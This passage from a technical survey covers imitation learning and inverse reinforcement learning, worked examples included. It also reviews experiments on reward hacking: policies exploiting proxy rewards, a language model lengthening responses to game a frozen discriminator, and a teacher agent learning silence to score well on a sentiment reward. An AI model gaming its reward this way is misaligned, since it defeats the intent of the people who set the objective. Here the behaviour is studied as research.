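Behavioural cloning is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting a probability model to data, and needs neither a game nor a reward. The theory of how fast its error shrinks with more data is well developed. Ke and colleagues note that behavioural cloning also minimises the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over whole trajectories to the learner's, because the transition probabilities cancel.

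Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that maximum likelihood and entropy-regularised min-max inverse reinforcement learning are, under stated conditions, the same problem. They consider episodes of $T$ steps without discounting. Each reward $r$ in a given class has one soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$, which maximises return plus $\beta$ times entropy and achieves the value $J^{\ast}(r)$. For a recorded trajectory, the two methods have the losses

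$$\ell_{\text{game}}=J^{\ast}(r)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t),\qquad \ell_{\text{lik}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t|s_t).$$

The first measures how far the trajectory's return falls short of the best regularised value, and the second measures how unlikely its actions are under $\pi_r$.

The proof starts from the formula for a soft-optimal policy:

$$\beta\log\pi_r(a_t|s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]-V(s_t).$$

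Let $\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]$ be the luck in the transition, meaning how much better the next state was than the expected one. Replacing the expectation with $V(s_{t+1})-\delta_t$ and adding up over the trajectory cancels all the values except the first. That first value, $V(s_1)$, is $J^{\ast}(r)$ plus the luck $\delta_0$ in the starting state. The result is

$$\beta\,\ell_{\text{lik}}=\ell_{\text{game}}+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

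Luck averages to zero over all the trajectories the expert could produce, so with unlimited data the two methods minimise the same function up to the factor $\beta$. With finite data, the luck in the recorded trajectories may not average to zero, and it depends on the reward being considered. The equivalence then holds only if the dynamics are deterministic.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example in which this matters. The agent starts in state $x$. Action $a$ leads to state $y$ for certain, while $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The first step pays nothing. In the second step, $b$ pays nothing and $a$ pays an unknown amount that depends on the state. The only demonstration shows an expert that chose $b$, happened to land in $y$, and then chose $a$. With $\beta=1$, three candidate rewards give these losses:

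| Payment for $a$ in $x$ and in $y$ | Game loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 2 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.19 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.31 |

The second reward is halfway between the other two. It has the best game loss of the three and the worst likelihood. If $y$ is worth much more than $x$, the risky action $b$ was a strange choice, which lowers the reward's likelihood. The game loss improves because the expert reached $y$, even though this was luck.

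The likelihood gives the more sensible result here, but its loss is harder to minimise. The loss is higher halfway between two rewards than at either of them, so it is not convex, and a search for the best reward can get stuck in a local minimum. The game loss is always convex in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the likelihood version to need less data when transitions are random, and they leave open whether any method can be both easy to compute and statistically optimal.

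The dilemma does not arise for language models because, as Sun and van der Schaar stress, appending a token to a text is a known, deterministic transition. The prompt is still random, but the two losses match if we take the prompts in the training data as the starting distribution.

### Where behavioural cloning fits

The equivalence does not bring cloning directly under the theorem of Husain and colleagues, which needs an objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. In terms of $\mu$, the cloning loss is

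$$-\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\,\log\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

Multiplying all of a state's entries in $\mu$ by the same positive number leaves the ratio, and so the loss, unchanged. A convex function of positive entries can have this property only if it is constant. Given two sets of entries $x$ and $y$ for one state, we can shrink $y$ almost to zero without changing its loss. The midpoint of $x$ and the shrunken $y$ is then nearly $x/2$, so its loss is nearly that of $x$. If the loss were convex, the midpoint's loss would be at most the average of the losses of $x$ and $y$, so the loss of $x$ would be at most that of $y$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the reverse inequality, so the two losses would have to be equal.

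The flow constraints do not restore convexity. Suppose all demonstrations in the two-state environment come from an expert that stays in B, while the learner starts in A.

| Learner | Share of B, stay | Share of B, move | Cloning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely enters B, then always stays | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters B at once, then stays half the time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Average of the two measures | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.511 |

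The loss of the averaged measure is well above 0.347, the average of the two losses. The learner that behaves badly in B also spends more time there, so it dominates the mixture.

However, the second half of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem connects cloning to a game. Maximum likelihood over any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is equivalent to min-max inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\beta\log\pi$ for $\pi$ in that class. This holds for any dataset, even with random transitions, because every state has value zero under such a reward, so it doesn't matter which state a transition leads to. The two results are compatible because this one concerns only the adversary's problem, in which the learner replies optimally to each reward. It does not exchange the maximum and the minimum, and the rewards $\beta\log\pi$ do not form a convex set, so the minimax theorem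 does not apply to them directly.

Cloning fits the theorem of Husain and colleagues if we replace state-action pairs with whole trajectories. The KL divergence from the expert's trajectory distribution is convex in the learner's distribution, and the learner's possible distributions form a convex set if its policy can depend on the whole history. A language model meets this condition because its state is the entire text. The adversary then rewards complete responses instead of single tokens, and the penalty on its choice of reward is the one already derived for $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E,\mu)$.

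### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved a related result for supervised fine-tuning, the cloning step in the training of language models. It is a special case of IQ-Learn, the method that trains one function $Q$ to determine both a policy and a reward. The proof is short. Remove the penalty on squared rewards from IQ-Learn's objective and set the discount factor to one. For a response of $H$ tokens, the objective is

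$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi_Q(a_t|s_t),$$

where the value at the end of the response is zero. The right side is the log-likelihood that fine-tuning maximises.

Without the penalty, the adversary in the game can choose any reward, so the learner must match the expert exactly. Fine-tuning is therefore the extreme case, in which the objective does not relax this requirement. Any relaxation comes from the network, the limited data and the decision to stop training.

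Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive the fine-tuning loss differently, by matching distributions with a KL penalty for departing from the base model. They attribute the loss to total variation, whose conjugate is the identity function, but only for rewards within a fixed range. Ke and colleagues enforce this range by squashing the discriminator's output. Wang and colleagues place no such limit on rewards, so their derivation also describes exact matching.

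This explains why, as Wang and colleagues noticed, the base model enters the final loss only as a constant and does not restrain training. If the learner has to match the expert exactly, a penalty for moving away from the base model cannot change the solution. They compensated with a smaller learning rate, which in the best case raised a model's win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6% to 21.5%, measured after further training on pairs of responses labelled as better and worse.

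Li, Vu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that fine-tuning learns a token-level reward that explains the demonstrations. This is true in a weak sense because, by Eysenbach and Levine's converse, every policy is the maximum-entropy policy for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities, so even a badly trained model has an implicit reward.

Their experiments support the claim further. They rewarded each token by how much its log-probability had risen over the second half of fine-tuning, then trained the model further on that reward. This improved on plain fine-tuning for four base models. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked answer about overtime pay, the wrong digit received a low reward. The model's probabilities evidently contain information that sampling does not fully use. But the extra training also pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning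 was already moving it, which could help even if the reward is not anybody's goal.

They also state a theorem that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. The proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution. But the theorem also requires a strongly convex penalty, so the reward at the solution would then be whichever reward minimises that penalty, typically zero, regardless of the demonstrations. An entropy-regularised learner with zero reward acts as randomly as it can, so it would not match most experts. The argument works if we measure the learner's distance from the game's solution instead of from the expert.

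### Predicting the expert and updating beliefs

Maximum entropy can be justified as a forecasting strategy. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the expert's actions and is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action taken. The forecaster knows only some averages from the demonstrations and wants to minimise its expected loss against the worst expert consistent with them. Grünwald and Dawid show in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that, under suitable conditions, the best choice is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the averages.

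For example, suppose we know that an expert takes the first of three actions 90% of the time but not how it divides the rest. The maximum-entropy forecast is $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, and its average loss is 0.394 however the expert divides the remaining 10%. The forecast $(0.9, 0.09, 0.01)$ has an average loss of 0.555 if the expert takes the third action the remaining 10% of the time.

Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, apply this to imitation. In their game, the adversary chooses the demonstrator's policy, which must match the average features of the recorded behaviour. With the log loss, the solution is the maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning policy. They argue that this approach treats noisy demonstrations cautiously, because the learner assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond those averages.

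This game and the worst-case reading can describe the same optimisation with different adversaries. Each feature-matching constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight of that feature in a reward. Solving for the demonstrator gives the forecasting game, while solving for the multipliers gives entropy-regularised min-max inverse reinforcement learning. The guarantee from the forecasting game limits the forecaster's log loss, whereas the guarantee from the min-max form limits the return that the learner loses.

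The forecasting account also allows a more flexible choice of loss. Bashiri and colleagues replace the log loss with others, each of which has its own generalised entropy. For losses that add up over state-action pairs, they solve the game with a number of variables proportional to the number of pairs. An earlier method that mixed deterministic policies could need exponentially many.

Bayesian inference explains the KL penalty in a similar spirit. For a single decision with reference policy $\pi_0$,

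$$\sum_a\pi\,r-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_r)+\text{constant},\qquad \pi_r\propto\pi_0\,e^{\beta r}.$$

The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, which has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{\beta r}$ as the likelihood. In the earlier example, with an expert at $(0.9, 0.1)$ as the reference and estimated rewards of 0 and 1, the second action's likelihood is $e$ times the first's. This gives the same policy as the game, $(0.768, 0.232)$, without an adversary. A Bayesian sets $\beta$ by how strongly the reward counts as evidence, while a designer worried about the worst case sets it by how wrong the reward might be. Both would lower $\beta$ for a less reliable reward.

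Over many steps, the match with Bayes' rule is exact only if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, conditioning on a high reward would also change the probabilities of chance events, which the agent cannot control. Eysenbach and Levine write the regularised problem as finding the achievable policy closest to a reward-weighted distribution over trajectories, which the agent may be unable to produce.

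### An expert who errs one time in ten

The accounts are easiest to tell apart when the expert makes mistakes. Suppose an expert faces the same choice repeatedly and takes the right action nine times in ten. The right action has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, but the learner does not know these rewards.

Distance minimisation trains the learner to match the expert's behaviour, including its errors. A learner at $(0.9, 0.1)$ has a distance of zero and errs as often as the expert. A learner trained with $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$ that can only follow deterministic policies would always take the right action, at a distance of 0.105, and would outperform the expert only because it could not copy the expert exactly.

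Maximum likelihood also copies the demonstrator's errors. If the demonstrator acts correctly with probability 0.9 and errs with probability 0.1, maximum likelihood fits those probabilities. A policy that never errs has infinite loss if the data contain even one mistake, because it assigns that mistake zero probability.

Reward inference gives the right action a reward $2.197\lambda$ higher than the wrong one. Training on this reward with the same entropy bonus reproduces the expert's 10% error rate, halving the bonus cuts it to 1.2%, and removing the bonus eliminates the errors. This ability to correct the expert is the account's great attraction, but it relies on the assumption that whatever the expert does less often is a mistake. If the expert erred six times in ten, removing the bonus would make the learner always choose the wrong action. The rarer choice may also not be an error. Eysenbach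 and Levine cite extensive evidence that people and animals spread their choices in proportion to the payoffs. They also cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always did this, while rats nearly always took the better option.

If an expert takes the right action 90% of the time, a forecaster trained with log loss assigns probability 0.9 to the right action and 0.1 to the wrong one. If the loss is instead the probability of choosing differently from the expert, the best policy always takes the right action, since it disagrees with the expert 10% of the time, compared with 18% for an independent copy of the expert. Whether a policy trained to predict the expert also copies its errors therefore depends on the loss. A Bayesian who takes the expert's policy as the prior keeps the 10% error rate until evidence about the reward arrives. With an estimated reward of 1 for the right action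 and 0 for the wrong one, and $\beta=1$, the error rate falls to 3.9%.

Under the worst-case reading, the learner copies the expert's errors because any other policy would do worse than the expert under some reward. A learner that never takes the "wrong" action loses 0.1 if that action was the valuable one, and nothing in the demonstrations rules this out. An entropy bonus can make errors more frequent. With the chi-squared distance and an entropy bonus of strength one, the learner errs 17% of the time, because the penalty on rewards stops the adversary from choosing a reward strong enough to enforce the expert's full preference. The remedy, as in Syed and Schapire's game, is information about the reward, such as knowing that the first action is at least as good as the second.

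An expert's errors may also be systematic. An expert might choose correctly in nine situations but always brake too late in a tenth, when driving on ice. Under all the accounts, a learner that treats each situation separately copies this mistake. Reward inference can correct it if a single simple reward has to explain all ten situations, because the nine correct choices then influence the inferred reward more than the wrong one does. The correction comes from restricting the reward class, and it does harm if the tenth situation really is different.

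| Account | Target | Relation to the worst-case reading | Copies the random errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance minimisation | The expert's occupancy measure | Equivalent if the distance is convex in $\mu$ | Yes |
| Reward inference | A reward that explains the expert | Overlaps in the mathematics, conflicts over what the reward means | Only if the learner keeps the entropy bonus |
| Maximum likelihood | The expert's action probabilities | Equivalent to the entropy-regularised game with unlimited data or deterministic dynamics | Yes |
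| Prediction and Bayesian inference | The best forecast, or an updated prior | Overlaps: often the same policy, with a different adversary or none | Yes with log loss, less with reward evidence |
| Worst-case reward | The smallest guaranteed loss relative to the expert | — | Yes, unless the designer restricts the rewards |

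## Experiments on regularised policies under wrong rewards

The guarantees derived so far cover the rewards in a set that the penalty fixes in advance. Experiments are needed to show whether a regularised policy also copes with an ordinary mistake in its reward, but few test this directly.

### Altered rewards in small control tasks

Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus, on altered rewards and measured its return under the original ones. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole up and balances it, they added a random amount averaging 5 to every reward of −5 or lower. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or lower. Over 1,000 test episodes, policies trained with a moderate entropy bonus earned more of the original reward than policies trained with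 none. Entropy weights of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah were too high and reduced performance.

Husain and colleagues picked the alteration by hand rather than using the worst case from their theorem, and neither task involved demonstrations. The theory also does not cover the Pendulum test. In every bad state, the true reward is about 5 lower than the altered one for all actions, because Pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on the pole's angle and speed. A policy regulariser's robust set excludes any change that lowers the reward of every action in a state, however strong the penalty is. Something else therefore probably explains the benefit. The alteration gives a position worth −5 about the same reward as the upright one, and a more random policy may be less likely to settle there.

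Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where the reward is 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping into water. They computed the worst-case change to the rewards for three strengths of entropy bonus. Next to the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent is indifferent between its moves. With four equally likely moves as the reference, the adversary can cut a reward by at most $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ times the strength of the bonus. The experiment confirms that the trained policies satisfy the equilibrium conditions, but it does not measure their returns under changed rewards.

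Eysenbach and Levine did measure worst-case returns in the ten small random problems described earlier. In one test of changed dynamics, they trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then placed a barrier in its path. The deterministic policy from ordinary reinforcement learning almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round it. They report that robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight. This is somewhat at odds with the harm that Husain and colleagues saw from large weights, though the two studies tested different disturbances.

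### Rewards correlated with a proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) provides a more demanding test. The designer has a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one, and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. Under a 2025 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward may be any function with a given correlation with the proxy on the steps the reference takes. On steps the reference never takes, the two rewards can differ without limit.

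We can derive the worst case by splitting the reward into parts. Let $\mu_0$ be the reference's occupancy measure, and let $p$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under $\mu_0$. Scale the true reward $R$ in the same way and write $\omega$ for the correlation. Then

$$R = \omega\,p + \sqrt{1-\omega^2}\;u,$$

where $u$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $p$. The adversary controls only $u$.

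Now split the learner's ratio $t=\mu/\mu_0$ in the same way, as $t = 1 + m\,p + e$. Here $m=\langle p,\mu\rangle$ is the learner's proxy return, and $e$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $p$. The variance of $t$ under $\mu_0$ is the chi-squared divergence, so $\chi^2(\mu,\mu_0) = m^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[e^2]$. The learner's average of $u$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[t\,u]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[e\,u]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at least $-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[e^2]}$, a value that the adversary reaches by making $u$ proportional to $-e$. Therefore

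$$\min_R\,\langle R,\mu\rangle \;=\; \omega\,m \;-\; \sqrt{1-\omega^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu,\mu_0)-m^2}.$$

The adversary lowers the reward for whatever the learner does more often than the reference, except for the part of the change that follows the proxy. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The reference earns 0 on this scale, so the formula is a lower bound on the learner's improvement over the reference.

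Liu and colleagues say that earlier work on robustness and regularisation does not cover their problem, because the correlation links the rewards in different states. But the second square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on $\mu$, so the objective is concave in $\mu$ and the theorem of Husain and colleagues applies. The adversary can use any permitted reward without penalty, and cannot use any others.

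At zero correlation, the formula becomes $-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$, which is never positive. The reference scores 0, so copying it is optimal. Any policy with $t=1+m\,p$ also scores 0 and is equally optimal.

The formula also doesn't favour moderate departures from the reference, because moving twice as far in the same direction doubles both the gain and the penalty. Either no departure helps, or the best policy moves as far as the environment allows and stops doing something that the reference does.

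For example, suppose the reference policy chooses each of three actions with equal probability and the proxy rewards are 1.225, 0 and −1.225. With $\omega=0.5$, the true rewards must be either $(1.225, -1.225, 0)$ or $(0, 1.225, -1.225)$. The main rival to Liu and colleagues' Max-Min method is Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). When the proxy has variance 1, ORPO maximises the proxy return minus $\sqrt{1-\omega^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

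| Policy | Proxy return | First true reward | Second true reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first action | 1.225 | 1.225 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO: 0.704, 0.296, 0 | 0.862 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Max-Min: 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

Dividing ORPO's objective by $\omega$ also gives a valid but looser lower bound. For ORPO's policy, this bound is 0.225, while the actual worst case is 0.362.

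### Results in five environments

In practice the ratio $t$ is unknown, so both methods train a discriminator to estimate it. Liu and colleagues trained their discriminator for longer than the original ORPO does, and also tested ORPO with the longer training. The five environments involve traffic control, where the proxy replaces commuting time with speed; pandemic policy, where the proxy omits political cost; insulin control; a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes; and a language model. For the language model, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward is one with 8 billion.

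| Environment | Correlation used | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

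Max-Min has the better worst case throughout, and ORPO has the higher true reward in three environments. ORPO had an advantage on true reward because its penalty strength came from a search that used the true reward, which a designer would not have. Liu and colleagues chose the correlation for Max-Min by worst-case return.

Longer discriminator training accounts for part of the difference. It improved ORPO's worst case in all four environments tested, and in Tomato it raised that worst case to −1.09, above Max-Min's. These figures exclude steps that the reference policy never takes. Max-Min takes about a third as many of these steps in Tomato, but including them would put its worst case above that of ORPO with longer discriminator training only if their reward could fall below about −13,500 on the normalised scale.

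By the formula, the reference has a worst case of exactly 0, and every worst case in the table is negative. Copying the reference would therefore give a better guarantee than any of these policies, a comparison Liu and colleagues do not make. Max-Min was supposed to find the policy with the best guarantee, so its training did not succeed.

Tests at other correlations support the same conclusion. A correlation as low as 0.1 should make the learner cautious, but Max-Min then earned less true reward than the reference in all four environments used for these tests, including −1,428 against −1,004 in Traffic and 0.13 against 5.96 in Tomato. Across nine correlations in each environment, it fell below the reference in 23 of 36 cases. A likely cause is error in the estimated ratio. The method computes the ratio as the exponential of a network's output and then squares it, so errors on a few rare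 steps can dominate the penalty.

A narrower set of rewards gave better results. The linear version of Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a combination of named features with non-negative weights. It guaranteed improvements over the reference policy of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, the only positive guarantees that Liu and colleagues report. These guarantees depend on the assumption that the named features include all those in the true reward. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

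The average results were more encouraging than the worst-case results. Liu and colleagues scored the trained policies on 1,000 random weightings of the features at each of several correlations. In Traffic and Pandemic, Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and the reference policy had the lowest average.

### A reward learned from demonstrations

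Unlike the experiments above, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns its reward from an expert. It trains language models with PARED, a form of adversarial imitation learning with a KL penalty. PARED describes each response by eight numbers that cover its helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, its mix of topics, and its length. It fits a simple discriminator to these features, their squares and their products, and refits it to recent responses during training.

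The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a response came from the expert, whereas GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$. With an ideal discriminator, $D=1/(1+t)$, so the reward is $-\log(1+t)$. This is the adversary's reply for a different f-divergence, twice the KL divergence from an equal mixture of learner and expert to the expert. Unlike GAIL's reward, it has no lower limit on responses that the expert never gives. The small set of features makes this much less severe, since a harmful response can share its features with an acceptable one.

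Wiliński and colleagues used demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, excluding ties.

| Training | Starting model | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original | 79.0 | 57.9 |
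| PARED | Original | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| PARED | Fine-tuned | 85.8 | 65.5 |

PARED beat fine-tuning from either starting point when there were few demonstrations, but helped only as a second stage when there were many. Direct preference optimisation was trained with the demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own responses as rejected ones. It reached 82.0% from the fine-tuned model with 4,000 demonstrations, and its 95% interval overlaps PARED's.

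PARED's learned reward did not always beat a simpler one, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores with no discriminator. When training started from the original model, maximising the simpler reward gave a win rate of 72.4%, level with PARED. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the win rate was 73.8%, well behind PARED. But when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fine-tuned Gemma model, the simpler reward won 75.9% and PARED 61.8%.

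### Freezing the adversary

Wiliński and colleagues also ran PARED with the discriminator frozen after its first fit. This turns the game into ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, which in theory is not guaranteed to produce an imitator.

In the run that started from the fine-tuned model, the frozen reward rose with response length. The average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked a demonstration above one of the model's responses only 7.6% of the time, although it was trained to prefer demonstrations. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminator ranked the demonstration higher 54% of the time, close to chance.

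| Features | Starting model | Frozen: % won | Refitted: % won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including length | Original | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Eight, including length | Fine-tuned | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7 | 84.6 |

This is good evidence that the adversary has to keep responding when the learner can exploit one of the features. Without the length feature, refitting made little difference. Starting from the original model, dropping length also helped more than refitting did. A larger feature set gives the adversary more rewards to choose from, which broadens the guarantee, but here the judge rated the resulting answers worse.

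PARED tests whether adversarial imitation is useful. Its main experiments do not test whether the worst-case reading is correct, because they do not score the policies under a range of rewards or check a bound on the imitation gap. The judge's preferences are only one reward that the learner never saw, and there is no reason to think that eight features can express them. The results also fit the distance account poorly. PARED reduced a measure of the distance between the model's features and the demonstrations' by 69% when it started from the original Qwen model, but increased it when it started from the fine-tuned model, where it won most often. Something other than closer imitation, perhaps the judge's preference for certain styles, must explain part of that gain.

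### When the reference is itself an imitator

PARED's KL penalty keeps the policy near a language model, and Liu and colleagues' reference policies in Traffic and Pandemic were behavioural clones. In both cases the penalty keeps the policy near an imitation of the people whose behaviour the designer trusts. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argued that using an imitation in place of the people themselves can undo the penalty's protection.

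They first suppose that a trusted person never takes a certain action and that an imitator gives it a probability of 0.01. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which training minimises, is then only 0.01. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any model that fits the data and any event that has not happened yet, there is another model that agrees with the first until the event happens and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. If describing the event and the reward takes $k$ more bits of program, the second model's prior weight is at least $2^{-k}$ times the first's. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator always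 gives the switch some probability. An agent that makes the switch therefore adds at most about $k$ bits in total to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues to maximise reward.

More demonstrations hardly help. They only make the agent wait for a more complex unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

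One experiment tested for the effect in Mixtral, a strong open language model at the time. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was a sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing as well, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted silence.

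A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, so a small divergence per token offers little reassurance.

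The evidence is limited because it comes from only six agents (a seventh was discarded as poorly trained) and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple behaviours but not the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple.

This is consistent with the theorem about robust sets, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the imitator's small probabilities can be used in place of the expert's. If the reference is a person who never takes an action, the adversary can cut that action's reward without limit. When the reference is an imitator that takes the action once in 22,000 times, a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ limits the cut to $\log 22{,}000\approx 10$. Suppose the estimated reward puts this action 20 above the alternative, while its true reward is −1,000. The policy regularised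 towards the imitator then takes the action almost every time, and the guarantee does not apply because the true reward lies far outside the robust set.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person.

### Pessimistic imitators and pessimistic rewards

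Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose two equally plausible models give three actions probabilities of $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.2)$. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them to $(0.85, 0.05, 0.1)$. The cautious imitator uses $(0.8, 0, 0)$ and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

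If the true expert is among the plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least its divergence from the expert, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the expert. In earlier work, Cohen and colleagues proved that the cubed probability of asking for help, summed over all time, is finite, so requests become rare. The method is intractable as defined, and they have not tested it in experiments. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it but hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

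Designers can train several reward models and give each response its lowest score, which puts the caution in the reward itself rather than in a penalty that implies an adversary. This is more pessimistic than the game, where the adversary must choose one reward for the whole policy. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Taking the lowest score for each response gives 0 for both, so every policy gets 0. In the game, a policy that picks each response half the time gets 0.5 whichever reward the adversary chooses. The lowest scores form a fixed reward, so some deterministic policy is always optimal and randomising has no advantage.

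An ensemble of reward models also protects only against errors on which its members disagree. If every member gives long answers too high a reward, the minimum over the ensemble is too high as well. A KL or chi-squared penalty does not depend on disagreement, because it discourages any departure from the reference policy, including harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues included a reward ensemble, a method Eisenstein and colleagues introduced in 2023, in their language-model test. It achieved the highest proxy reward of any method but raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, while Max-Min reached 16.32 and ORPO 16.51. In this one test, penalising distance from the reference worked better than improving the reward model. The two approaches can be combined, and Liu and colleagues suggest using a more robust reward model as the proxy in their own method.
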